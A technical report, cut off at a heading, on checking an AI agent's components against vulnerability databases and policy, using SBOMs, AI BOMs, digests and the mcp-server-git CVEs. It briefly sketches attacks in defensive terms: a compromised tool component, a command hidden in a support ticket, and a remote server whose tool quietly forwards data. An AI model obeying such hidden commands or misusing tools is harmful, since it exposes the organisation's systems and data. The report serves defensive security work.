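# Checking AI agent components against known vulnerabilities and organisational policy

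## What the check is and what an AI agent is made of

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it use tools and act over several steps. The organisation that runs an agent usually gets most of its parts from elsewhere, such as software packages, programs that connect the model to other systems, downloaded model weights, access to a model on another company's servers, and datasets. Before deploying the agent, the organisation can look up each part in public records of known problems and check whether its own rules allow that part. The result is a decision to allow the deployment, allow it with a warning, or block it.

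### How an agent works

For example, an employee might tell a company's internal AI support agent that the build server has started rejecting logins. The orchestration code, which is the program that runs the agent, sends this message to a language model along with a list of tools. The model outputs a request to use one of the tools, such as a search through old tickets. The orchestration code runs the search, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which may then request to read recent changes to the server's configuration. This cycle repeats until the model produces a reply for the employee or the code reaches a limit and stops.

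Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more fully as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state between turns, carries out plans towards a goal, and changes its surroundings through tools or messages to other agents. Chu divides an agent by function into a foundation model, a planning module, memory, a layer that runs tools, an interface to other agents, and the orchestration around them.

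That division helps a designer decide where to put defences, but it is less suited to a component check because a function such as memory has no supplier or version number. The database package that stores the memories has both, and the data inside it has an origin. In this check, a component is therefore any separately supplied part of an agent: a package, a tool server, a model or a dataset.

A flaw in one component can expose everything the agent has access to. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component and grants it broad access without much review. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent to reach account-management functions, and then moves on to neighbouring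 agents that handle billing and refunds. Weak permissions contribute as much to the damage as the compromised component, but a scheduling add-on is the kind of component a team might install without checking it.

### The parts and where they come from

Most teams build their orchestration code on an imported library. That library depends on other **packages**, which depend on more packages in turn. These indirect packages, called transitive dependencies, run with the same access as the rest of the program, even though nobody on the team chose them.

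**MCP servers.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as files, databases and search engines. The AI company Anthropic introduced it to replace the separate connectors that developers had been maintaining for each data source. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through MCP. The application that runs the agent, called the host, creates one client for each server, so each connection is separate. According to the MCP documentation, servers are meant to receive only the context they need and not see the whole conversation.

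A local MCP server runs on the same machine as the agent, while a remote one runs on its operator's platform and the agent reaches it over a network. The difference matters greatly for a component check, because an organisation holds a copy of a local server's program and decides when to upgrade it, but has only the address of a remote server. Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, offers its MCP server in both forms and recommends the hosted one partly because its users always have the latest version. This also means that the hosted program can change without the customer doing anything.

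An MCP server also differs from an ordinary package because it gives the model tool names, plain-language descriptions and parameter lists. A version number doesn't cover these, but they affect which tools the agent picks and how it uses them. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) concludes that a reviewer needs to see both which program is installed and how much authority its descriptions present to the agent.

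**Downloaded checkpoints.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a checkpoint is one saved version of those weights. Some developers publish checkpoints for anyone to download (open-weight models). Others then fine-tune these checkpoints, which means training them further on a narrower task, and publish the result under a new name. A checkpoint can therefore have several producers, and the one named on the download page may know little about how the original developer trained the model.

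When an organisation uses a model through an API (an interface for programs), its software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The organisation does not receive the model's weights. Each request includes a model name, which may refer to one fixed version or be a floating name such as "latest", which the provider can point to a new model at any time.

**Datasets.** Training data shapes a model's weights, so its influence remains after training even if the data is no longer available. The agent searches retrieval data while it is running and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. Deleting a bad document from a retrieval dataset therefore takes effect at the next search, but deleting it from a training set does not change existing checkpoints.

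### The example agent

The support agent described above is the example throughout this report. The agent and the company that runs it are fictional, but one of the agent's six components, mcp-server-git, is a real program from Anthropic that lets an agent work with code repositories. The other five represent common types of component.

| Component | Kind | Job in the agent | Supplier | Where it runs | How the configuration names it |
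|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration library | Python package | Runs the cycle between model and tools | Open-source project | Company's servers | Package name and exact release |
| mcp-server-git | Local MCP server | Reads code and configuration repositories | Anthropic | Company's servers | Release 2025.7.1 |
| Ticketing server | Remote MCP server | Reads and updates support tickets | Ticketing vendor | Vendor's servers | Web address |
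| Ticket classifier | Open-weight checkpoint, fine-tuned | Sorts requests by topic and urgency | A third party, working from another developer's model | Company's servers | Name of a repository on a download site |
| Main model | API model | Plans, selects tools, drafts replies | Model provider | Provider's servers | Floating name, "latest" |
| Support archive | Retrieval dataset | Supplies answers to earlier problems | Company's own tickets, merged with public troubleshooting posts | Company's servers | Folder name |

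Only the first two rows have a release number. The other four names could all refer to something different next month without any change to the team's configuration file.

### Records of problems and lists of parts

A disclosed software vulnerability usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label for that one vulnerability that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. The details are in an advisory, a published notice that describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix.

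A typical example is *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), a record in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. The record has a GitHub advisory identifier and lists CVE-2025-68143 as another name for the flaw. It describes a tool that would create a repository in any folder the server could reach, which the maintainers dealt with by removing the tool. It also gives the package's name, the range of affected releases and the first fixed release in machine-readable form. A scanner needs these three items and an equally exact list of what the organisation is running.

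A software bill of materials (SBOM) provides that account. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with 17 partner organisations, describes an SBOM as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients". It is nested because each component may have components of its own. The list must be machine-readable because a modern organisation uses far more software than its staff could check by hand.

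An AI BOM extends the list to models, datasets and tool servers. Some researchers call it an ML-BOM, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) calls it an "SBOM for AI" in its voluntary guidelines of May 2026. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes it as a map of an AI system's supply chain, its components and their dependencies. *AIGen* (2026), which presents a generator for such lists, notes that few tools can yet produce them automatically in a standard format.

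### The check as a procedure

An inventory protects nothing until somebody compares it with something. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group makes this point about its own guidelines: an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself, and organisations need to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The check takes three inputs, namely the inventory, outside records of known problems, and the organisation's rules. It runs as follows:

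1. List every component of the agent, with enough detail to tell one version from another.
2. Look up each component in the outside records. For packages and local servers these are mainly vulnerability databases. For models they include notices that a producer or a download site has withdrawn a checkpoint.
3. Compare each component with the organisation's rules, for instance on approved suppliers, licences and training data.
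4. Record each match as a finding, which is one component tied to one vulnerability, one withdrawal or one broken rule.
5. Turn the findings into a verdict of allow, warn or block at the deployment gate, the point that an agent has to pass before it goes live.

Step 2 checks whether anyone already knows of a problem with the component, and step 3 checks whether the organisation's own rules permit its use. CISA covers both in one sentence, which suggests mapping SBOM data to security advisories or to an organisation's database of approved and not-approved software. The two checks are easy to conflate, but there are good reasons to keep them separate.

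The two answers are independent. The example agent's ticket classifier might have no publicly known vulnerabilities but come from a supplier the company bars, while the orchestration library might come from an approved supplier but have a serious vulnerability in the release the agent runs. The remedies also differ, since upgrading a package can remove a known vulnerability but won't help if the rules exclude the supplier.

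The vulnerability check and the policy check go out of date in different ways. Outsiders keep the records of known vulnerabilities and can publish a new advisory on any day, while the organisation's rules change only when it changes them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions "that are regularly verified as secure", which combines both checks in one list. That can work if the organisation keeps rechecking the list. Otherwise, a tool that passed in March will still be on it in June, even if someone has since published a flaw in it.

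Missing information also means something different in each case. If a database holds no record for a component, the component may be sound, nobody may have examined it, or the lookup may have used the wrong name, so the missing record is weak evidence at best. Under a rule, missing information can itself be enough to break it. If the company requires a known source for all training data and the fine-tuner has published none, the classifier breaks the rule as it stands. This is one reason CISA wants the author of an SBOM to state whether a missing item is unknown or deliberately withheld. If a supplier has withheld the information, the company can at least ask for it.

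### What the check leaves out

The check looks only for flaws that somebody has already published. It relies on code review, penetration testing and automated bug-hunting to discover new ones. A malicious package that went online this morning will pass a lookup if nobody has reported it yet.

The check also does not test how a model behaves. An agent whose six components have no findings can still give employees wrong instructions or follow a command that an attacker has hidden in a ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the agent misbehave) under different headings from the management of third-party components. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again listed red teaming and the validation of third-party tools as separate measures.

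Chu offers a more formal argument for keeping them apart. If a defence reads only one kind of input and an attack leaves traces only in another, the defence receives the same input whether or not the attack happens, so it is no more likely to raise an alarm when the attack happens. Much of this follows directly from the assumption, and real attacks often leave traces in more than one place, but the argument fits the hidden command well. The component check reads package versions, model names and supplier records before deployment, and the ticket arrives afterwards and changes none of them.

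A list of components also gives little idea of what the agent may do. It can show that an agent includes an email library, but not whether the agent can send a message outside the company without human approval. Dutta and Moharir (2026) tried to measure this gap in *AgentRiskBOM*. They described 13 open-source agents and drew up 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories, such as misuse of credentials and missing approval steps. For each category that applied to an agent, they checked whether each type of list has the minimum fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. SBOM-type lists had these fields in 10.5% of these cases, AI BOM-type lists in 20.9%, and their own format in 100%. The 100% figure means little because they both chose the risks and designed the format to cover them. Most of the categories concern permissions and approvals, which neither of the other two types was built to record,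 so the two lower figures are more informative, although a different set of risks would have changed them.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy in its minimum contents for an AI BOM, because this would help in judging the damage a compromise could do. It acknowledged the point but left the item out, noting that jurisdictions may deal with autonomy in other ways, including through safety requirements. For now, even a complete AI BOM on the G7 model need not record whether a company's support agent can close a ticket or change a repository without asking anyone, so the company has to check the agent's permissions to find out.

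## Listing and identifying an agent's components

A scanner finds known vulnerabilities by matching names, so a wrong name in the inventory leads to a wrong result. Suppose the example company lists its code-repository server as "Anthropic Git connector". A search of OSV under that name returns nothing, but a search for `mcp-server-git` returns the git_init advisory. The inventory also needs the release number, because without it nobody can tell whether the company runs an affected release or a fixed one.

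The list also has to be complete. CISA wants the recipient of an SBOM to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability does not affect them if the vulnerable component isn't listed. That inference fails if the SBOM's author left the component out or entered it under a name that the vulnerability database does not use.

### Names, versions and digests

The most useful name for a package is a package URL (purl), a standard string that gives the package's ecosystem, name and version. The purl of the example agent's Git server is `pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git@2025.7.1`, in which `pypi` stands for the Python Package Index, the main public site for Python packages. A purl needs the ecosystem because unrelated projects on different sites can share a name. A program can write a purl from information the installer already has, without consulting a catalogue.

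The US National Vulnerability Database uses a different scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). A CPE name starts with the vendor, product and version, as in `cpe:2.3:a:vendor:product:version`, followed by further fields. It can name commercial software and operating systems that no package site distributes. It is less convenient for packages, because the vendor and product names come from the database's own dictionary and may differ from the name on the package site, so somebody has to find the right entry. CISA asks SBOM authors to include every identifier they have, so they don't need to choose between the two schemes.

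A version string is a label the producer picks, and it means little without the component's name. Some download sites let a producer replace the files and keep the same label. A commit identifier is more precise because it refers to one exact state of a repository in the version-control system Git. It suits code that a team takes straight from a repository, as well as checkpoints on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, where each model has its own Git repository. A purl can include the commit, as in `pkg:huggingface/owner/model@commit`.

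A digest is the output of running a file's contents through a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different digest, so a company can use it to verify that the file on its server is the one it reviewed, whoever hosts the download. Digests are poor search terms because vulnerability databases mostly file their records under names and version ranges, and a digest does not show whether a release came before or after the fix. An inventory therefore needs a name for looking up each component and a digest for confirming what it is.

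| Component of the example agent | Name for the lookup | What fixes the contents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration library | purl with the release | Digest of the package file | Transitive dependencies need their own entries |
| mcp-server-git (local) | purl with the release, or a commit if the company builds it from source | Digest of the package file or container image | Any tool descriptions the server assembles while running |
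| Ticketing server (remote) | Vendor's name and web address | Only the list of tools has a digest | The program behind the address |
| Ticket classifier | purl with the commit | Digest of each weights file | The original developer's model needs its own entry |
| Main model | Provider and dated model name | Nothing the company can compute | Whether the provider has changed the model |
| Support archive | Internal name and date | Digest of a saved copy | Where the public posts came from |

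Both the commit and the digests are worth recording for the classifier. The commit covers everything in the repository, including configuration files and any code, and a digest still identifies a weights file after someone copies it to another site.

### The official minimum contents

CISA's July 2026 guidance sets out 17 data fields for any SBOM. Nine describe the SBOM itself, such as its author, its date and the tool that produced it. The other eight describe each component: name, producer, version, identifiers, licence, dependencies, digest and the hash algorithm used to compute the digest. The digest and licence fields are new since the 2021 version, which covered only top-level dependencies. The new version also covers transitive ones. It adds no fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 guidelines.

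The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group intends its guidelines as an addition to the general SBOM fields. They have seven clusters:

- Metadata about the list itself.
- System-level properties, including the system's components, version and data flows.
- Models, including how their producers trained them and their known limitations.
- Dataset properties, which matter mainly for rules about training data.
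- Infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that the system needs to run.
- Security properties, such as access controls and certifications.
- Key performance indicators, such as uptime and results on robustness tests.

The model cluster should include at least one machine-readable identifier, preferably a common one such as a purl or CPE, and a digest of the weights or other model files. It also allows several producers, so the example company can list both the firm that fine-tuned the ticket classifier and the developer of the original model. CISA's general guidance allows only one producer per component. The G7 approach fits a fine-tuned checkpoint better, because a problem can come from either firm.

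The "vulnerability referencing" element, listed under security properties, is a link to a database or repository that records whether attackers can exploit known vulnerabilities in the model or system. The G7's example is a fixed link to the provider's own security repository. A link remains useful after new advisories appear, when a copied list of vulnerabilities would be out of date.

The G7 guidelines don't mention MCP servers, so the company has to decide where to list its two. The local one, mcp-server-git, fits reasonably well in the infrastructure cluster, which includes "tools used by the AI system" as an example of a software dependency. Its entry is usable because the general SBOM fields also apply, so it has a version, a purl and a digest. The remote ticketing server fits best under data flows, where the examples include the APIs of external services, but that element holds only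 a description or a link, so the entry is little more than a mention. Neither place has a field for tool descriptions.

### Recording a model and a tool server

Two file formats are in wide use, according to CISA: CycloneDX and SPDX (System Package Data Exchange). Each CycloneDX component has a type. A model has the type `machine-learning-model` and can include a model card, a block of fields on matters such as training and limitations. A local tool server is an ordinary application or library. An entry for mcp-server-git might look like this:

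```json
{
  "type": "application",
  "supplier": { "name": "Anthropic" },
  "name": "mcp-server-git",
  "version": "2025.7.1",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git@2025.7.1",
  "hashes": [
    { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "DIGEST-OF-PACKAGE-FILE" }
  ],
  "properties": [
    { "name": "example:tool-list-sha256",
      "value": "DIGEST-OF-TOOL-LIST" }
  ]
}
```

Each word in capitals stands in for 64 hexadecimal characters, and a full entry would add the licence and dependencies. Chu lists no CycloneDX equivalent for the digest of a tool's manifest, so the last item uses one of the format's general-purpose properties, which users can name as they like. Other organisations' software can read such a property but not interpret it. A remote server goes in a separate CycloneDX list of services, with a name, a web address and, if known, a version.

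SPDX 3.0 introduced profiles for AI models and datasets. The AI profile has a field for autonomy, which the G7 group decided not to make a separate element. SPDX has no special entry for a tool server, so a local one is listed as a software package. An organisation that asks suppliers for SPDX should specify version 3.0 or later, because the ISO edition that CISA cites is from 2021 and predates these profiles.

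Small departures from a format can make an entry hard to find. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample file that labels the model `ai-model`, which is not a CycloneDX type. The paper's validation script accepts any text in that field. Software that searches for models by the standard type would skip the entry.

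### How complete automatically generated lists are

Radanliev and colleagues define completeness as the percentage of a system's dependencies and model metadata that its component list captures. Their software lists declared dependencies before a program starts, tracks what the program loads while running, and then searches two vulnerability databases. They ran it on 17 data-science workflows with 6,520 components.

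Their results include no completeness percentage. The closest figure is for recall. In a benchmark against two established scanners, the system found 91.4% of the vulnerabilities it should have found. The misses came mainly from undeclared dependencies and from ambiguous version strings in older Linux containers. If the benchmark used the scanners' results as the answer key, a vulnerable dependency that all three tools overlooked would not count as a miss, and the true recall would be lower.

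Much more data is available for models alone. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit, which also scores each list out of 100. The generator multiplies each category's weight by the share of its fields that are present, adds the results, and reduces the total by a percentage if important fields are missing.

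| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Basic component data | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |

The points add up to about 57, and penalties reduce the mean score to 54.31. No model scored above 68.7. For a component check, the individual fields matter more than the total score. Every list had a name, a version and a package URL (purl), which is enough to start a vulnerability lookup. Licences were present in 73% of lists and dataset information in 39%, so many lists lack information needed to check an organisation's rules.

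The study by Erfan and colleagues mostly measures whether a field has any content. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than placeholders. A version field could be present without identifying an exact commit. The scores also reflect the generator's limits as well as what publishers document. Seven model-card fields, including intended use, were empty in all 97,940 lists. Model cards often have a section on intended use, so the generator probably failed to extract it.

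*AIGen* fills some of these gaps by copying structured data, such as training settings, from the platforms where developers keep it, and using a language model to write descriptive fields from code and documentation. Its developers rated 59% of 124 fields in eight projects as perfect and another 32% as good. The copied fields were rated highest, while the language model sometimes made things up. Errors in identifiers are more serious than errors in descriptions because they make the vulnerability lookup fail, so identifiers should always come from structured sources.

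### Lists designed for agents

Several researchers have proposed component lists specifically for agents. Chu's Agent Bill of Materials is the closest to an ordinary SBOM. Its main addition is digests of text that affects the agent but belongs to no package. It requires a digest of the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and allows one of the agent's initial memory. An entry for an MCP server contains the server's version, a digest of its program or manifest, its permissions and the date of its last security review. Chu has released a schema and a validator, but describes generating the list automatically as an open problem.

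*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar list for skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Each entry has a digest, declared permissions, dependencies and known CVEs. The file is compatible with CycloneDX 1.6, so existing vulnerability-management software can read it. Including the CVEs is convenient, but they are only as current as the file's last update.

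AgentRiskBOM, from Dutta and Moharir, focuses on what an agent may do and leaves packages and models to existing lists. It has fields for autonomy, approvals, credentials, memory and logging, and a digest for each tool's description. Dutta and Moharir scored four types of list on 16 capabilities and gave AgentRiskBOM 14 points, against 1 for an SBOM, 1.5 for an AI BOM and 2 for a list focused on machine learning. As with their risk scenarios, the result depended largely on what they chose to count. On 13 of the 16 capabilities, AgentRiskBOM got full marks and the other three got zero. At least one of those zeros is debatable, since SPDX 3.0 has a field for autonomy.

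Their other test is closer to practical use. They made 33 changes to the agents' declared configurations, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a program that compared the old and new lists identified every one. This is a good reason to keep such fields in a structured file. But the program only compares declarations, so it would miss a new tool that nobody had declared.

Separate entries also show little about how components interact. *AgentFlow* (2026) argues that a list should include connections, such as which agents can invoke which tools and which tools can access which resources. For the example agent, these connections would show that text from a support ticket reaches a model that can also read the company's code repositories.

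*MCP Pitfall Lab* extends a plain component list with each tool's description, parameter formats and safeguards. In a test with 24 cases, half of which had a known weakness, the plain list detected none of the 12 weaknesses and the fuller list detected all of them. But the fuller list also raised false alarms in 9 of the 12 sound cases. Flagging all 24 cases would have caught the same weaknesses with only three more false alarms. The fuller list may be more useful for comparing a server's old and new descriptions than for judging a server on its own.

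A component check needs only part of what these proposals contain. Digests of prompts and tool descriptions help show whether a component has changed, and the connections later help in judging how serious a vulnerability is.

### Names that stay the same while the component changes

The example agent's configuration names its main model only as "latest", so the model checked could differ from the one that answers the first request. The simplest fix is to use a dated model name, if the provider offers one. Some providers also return an exact model name with each response. The company can log these names to record which model answered on a given day, but logging does not prevent the model from changing later.

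Even with a dated name, the company has to trust the provider about which model it is running, because the company cannot compute a digest for weights it never receives. CISA and the G7 group tell list authors to mark such a digest as unknown. Chu suggests that providers issue a signed certificate that ties a model name to a specific version of the service, much as a web certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. The company would then have evidence of what the provider promised, but it would still have to trust the provider to keep that promise.

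The ticketing server is harder to identify. An MCP server can report a version to the agent, but its operator writes that text and can install new code without updating it. CISA says online services change so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer, and mentions snapshots through an API as one way to handle this. If the vendor provides no snapshots, the company can record the vendor's name, the web address, any reported version, the date and a digest of the tool list. It then knows whom to contact after an incident, but it cannot look up the packages inside the server.

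Tool descriptions can change on both kinds of server while the version number stays the same. The company can pin them as follows:

1. During the review, it requests the server's complete list of tools, with names, descriptions and parameter formats.
2. It puts the list into a fixed order, so that harmless reordering does not affect the result, and computes a digest.
3. It saves the digest in the inventory and keeps the full text beside it.
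4. Whenever the agent connects, the host computes the digest again before giving any description to the model. If the digest differs, the host blocks the server until somebody has compared the old text with the new.

For mcp-server-git, the package digest usually covers the descriptions because they are part of the program. If a server assembles its descriptions while running or fetches them from elsewhere, the tool-list digest is also necessary. Only the tool-list digest is available for the ticketing server, so the vendor could change the program to make "update a ticket" also send a copy to another address without changing the digest.

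### Pinning files and finding undeclared components

Pinning works similarly for files. The configuration lists the approved digest of a package or checkpoint, and the installer computes the digest of the download and stops if the two differ. Python's standard installer, pip, can enforce this for every package, including transitive dependencies. For the ticket classifier, the team pins the repository to a commit and adds the digests of the weights files.

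A matching digest shows only that the file is the same one the company approved. If that release was malicious, the company will keep installing it. A vulnerable release will also stay in place until somebody changes the pin, so pinning makes regular vulnerability lookups more important.

A pinned list can still omit components, and which ones depends on how it was made. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes tools that analyse compiled programs, tools that read package metadata and build files, and tools that inspect source code, which can also uncover hidden dependencies. CISA's guidance includes a field for the stage at which the author made the list. A list made before the build contains the components the team asked for, but may lack the system libraries that come with the container image.

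Other components appear only when the program runs. The system in *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) monitors modules that a program imports or connects while running. Radanliev and colleagues intercept imports and model loading. When they rebuilt software environments from their lists, the copies matched the originals at a rate of 98.7%. The differences came from operating-system libraries that the programs had fetched while running and that were missing from the original list.

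The example company can do a simpler version of this comparison by running the agent in a test environment and checking the inventory against the packages in the container, the modules and weights files that the agent loads, the MCP servers that the host connects to, and the model names in its API logs. Anything missing from the inventory needs an entry and a lookup. A listed component that never loads may be unnecessary, or the test may not have reached the function that uses it, so the team should keep it on the list while it is installed.

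Some entries will still lack a version or digest. Radanliev and colleagues recommend flagging a component as unverifiable if nobody can match it clearly to vulnerability records, rather than silently leaving it out. On the example agent's list, the ticketing server and the main model both get this flag.

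## Matching components to vulnerability databases

Vulnerability databases mostly describe software, so only two of the example agent's six components can be fully looked up: the orchestration library, with its dependencies, and mcp-server-git. For each package, a scanner finds the records that name it and checks whether the installed version is in the affected range. This check can fail if a name doesn't match, a range is wrong or a record is missing.

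### From a report to a database record

A person who finds a flaw normally reports it to the software's maintainers. The maintainers then request an identifier from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVEs for certain software. GitHub is the CNA for many open-source projects on its site. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE programme, and CISA sponsors it.

CVE-2025-68144 is one of three flaws in mcp-server-git that became public on the same day. A researcher reported it through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing vulnerabilities, and GitHub reserved the identifier on 15 December 2025. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) shows that GitHub filled in the record at 22:10 UTC on 17 December. The matching notice in GitHub's advisory database, *GHSA-9xwc-hfwc-8w59* (2025), appeared 40 minutes later, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had a copy of the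 record by 23:16. The NVD automatically imports new CVE records within about an hour, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

A CVE record contains the identifier, a description, references and usually the affected vendor, product and versions. The CNA writes all of this, and other organisations can attach more. CISA, for example, added an assessment to MITRE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) the day after publication. Several databases then copy the record and describe the affected software in their own way:

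| Database | Run by | How it names the affected software | Name for mcp-server-git |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | MITRE | Vendor and product, as the CNA wrote them | `modelcontextprotocol`, `servers` |
| NVD | NIST, the US standards institute | CPE names that its analysts add | `lfprojects:model_context_protocol_servers` |
| GitHub Advisory Database | GitHub | Ecosystem, package name and version range | PyPI, `mcp-server-git` |
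| OSV | Google | Ecosystem and package, or a code repository | GitHub's package name in some records, the repository in others |

ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency, runs the European Vulnerability Database (EUVD), which has its own identifiers. *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) describes EUVD entries as CVE references with information about products and services, whereas OSV and GitHub give package names and version ranges. OSV and GitHub are the better starting point for Python packages because they use the package names already in the inventory.

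GitHub's staff also review advisories before scanners rely on them. According to *Open Source, Open Threats* (2025), reviewers check that each advisory is valid and has a full description, an ecosystem and a package name. The paper counted more than 21,000 reviewed advisories. GitHub has reviewed all three mcp-server-git advisories.

These databases can refer to each other's entries mainly because they share CVE identifiers, so they depend heavily on the CVE programme. The programme nearly collapsed in 2025, when its US funding contract was about to expire (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*). CISA now has a new framework for it, which *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) covered in November.

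### The matching algorithm

A scanner that works with package names does roughly the following:

```
components = direct and transitive dependencies, with exact versions

for each component (ecosystem, name, version):
    records = lookup(ecosystem, normalise(name))
    for each record:
        if version is in the record's list of affected versions
           or introduced <= version < fixed for any of its ranges:
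               save (component, record)

for each component:
    merge saved records that share an identifier or alias
```

**Resolving dependencies.** A project file often lists only the packages the team chose, with a range of acceptable versions. A lock file also lists transitive dependencies and gives the exact version of every package. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) shows the difference this makes for gym, OpenAI's reinforcement learning library. Gym's project file lists 15 dependencies, but two popular SBOM generators, Syft and Trivy, each found only five because they ignored every dependency without a single fixed version. After Zhou and colleagues turned the project file into a lock file, both tools found the same 32 dependencies.

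When the comparison was repeated on existing lock files from 65 Python projects, both generators listed all 1,997 dependencies correctly. However, the correct answers were taken from the same lock files, so the result shows only that the generators can read a lock file.

**Normalising names.** PyPI ignores capital letters in package names and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as equivalent. A scanner has to apply this rule to both its inventory and its database. In the gym test, Trivy changed `typing_extensions` to `typing-extensions`, while Syft kept the underscore. Both names refer to the same PyPI package, but a scanner that compares the exact text would treat them as two.

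**Fetching records.** The scanner can query a database over the network or search a downloaded copy. A downloaded copy works offline and keeps the inventory private, but it lacks advisories published since its last update. The scanner searches by ecosystem and package name when it uses package URLs, and by the NVD's vendor and product names when it uses CPE.

Most advisories give a range of affected versions rather than a complete list. In GitHub's *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025), the advisory for CVE-2025-68143, the range starts at 0 and ends just before 2025.9.25. OSV's copy of the advisory also lists the 11 affected releases individually, so a scanner can check a component's version against either the range or the list.

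The scanner must compare versions as numbers, part by part. If it compares them as text, 2025.12.18 comes before 2025.9.25, because the character 1 comes before 9. It would then wrongly report CVE-2025-68143 in release 2025.12.18. The same mistake can hide a vulnerability. As text, the example agent's release 2025.7.1 comes after 2025.12.18, so the scanner would treat it as newer than a fix that came out five months later.

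Scanners can also reach different results from the same advisory because they treat pre-release versions differently. Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* that some tools include versions such as 1.4.0-alpha.1 in an affected range, while others ignore them unless the advisory names them.

**Merging duplicates.** The same flaw may appear as a CVE, a GitHub advisory and an entry in another catalogue. For example, GCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) also lists that flaw as GCVE-0-2025-68145. The scanner links records through their aliases and reports one finding per flaw and component. It should keep every original record, since the records may give different affected version ranges. It shouldn't merge flaws just because they look alike. The three flaws in mcp-server-git affect the same package and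 share a publication date, and two share a weakness category, but they need separate findings.

### Working through mcp-server-git

The example agent runs mcp-server-git 2025.7.1, and a lookup by package name returns three advisories. CVE-2025-68143, the git_init flaw, affects every release before 2025.9.25. CVE-2025-68144 covers two tools that passed unchecked arguments to Git, which could let a caller overwrite local files. GitHub's *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025) describes CVE-2025-68145, in which a setting meant to restrict the server to one repository did not stop it from working on others.

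Published sources disagree about which release first fixed CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145. MITRE's copies of the CVE records give 2025.12.17, while GitHub's advisories give 2025.12.18. In the CVE records, GitHub advised users to upgrade to 2025.12.17 once it came out, so it evidently wrote them before the release. The release list in piwheels' *mcp-server-git* goes from 2025.11.25 to 2025.12.18, with no 2025.12.17. GitHub last edited its two advisories on 20 December, after 2025.12.18 came out. The correct affected range for both CVEs is therefore every release before 2025.12.18.

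| Release | CVE-2025-68143 | CVE-2025-68144 | CVE-2025-68145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025.7.1 (example agent) | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| 2025.9.25 | Fixed | Affected | Affected |
| 2025.11.25 | Fixed | Affected | Affected |
| 2025.12.18 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| 2026.1.14 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The one-day error in the CVE records does not affect this table, because no listed release falls between the two dates. It would mainly cause problems for someone trying to install 2025.12.17.

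Other errors in version ranges do change whether a scan flags a release. Suppose a database listed 2025.9.25, the release that fixed the git_init flaw, as the fixed version for all three CVEs. The example company would still get three findings for 2025.7.1 and might upgrade to 2025.9.25. The next scan would find nothing, although that release still has two of the flaws. A scan would also wrongly pass release 2025.11.25.

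The opposite error has occurred in PT Security's *Unknown · Git-Mcp-Server · CVE-2025-68143*, which lists both 2025.9.25 and 2025.12.18 as upper limits for the git_init flaw. A scanner using the later limit would report the flaw in versions 2025.9.25 and 2025.11.25, even though the maintainers had already removed the git_init tool.

OSV's conversion of a CVE record shows how a correct version range can still fail to produce a match. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) contains both upper limits, 2025.12.17 from the CVE record and 2025.12.18 from the NVD, but it identifies the software by its code repository and doesn't name the PyPI package. Its list of affected versions contains only old repository labels such as 0.5.1 and `python-servers-0.6.2`, so a scanner that searched the list for 2025.7.1 would find nothing. OSV also has GitHub's advisory for the same flaw, which does name the package, so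 a lookup by ecosystem and package name succeeds. A scanner that merged the two records and kept only the converted CVE record would lose that match.

### The NVD's change of April 2026

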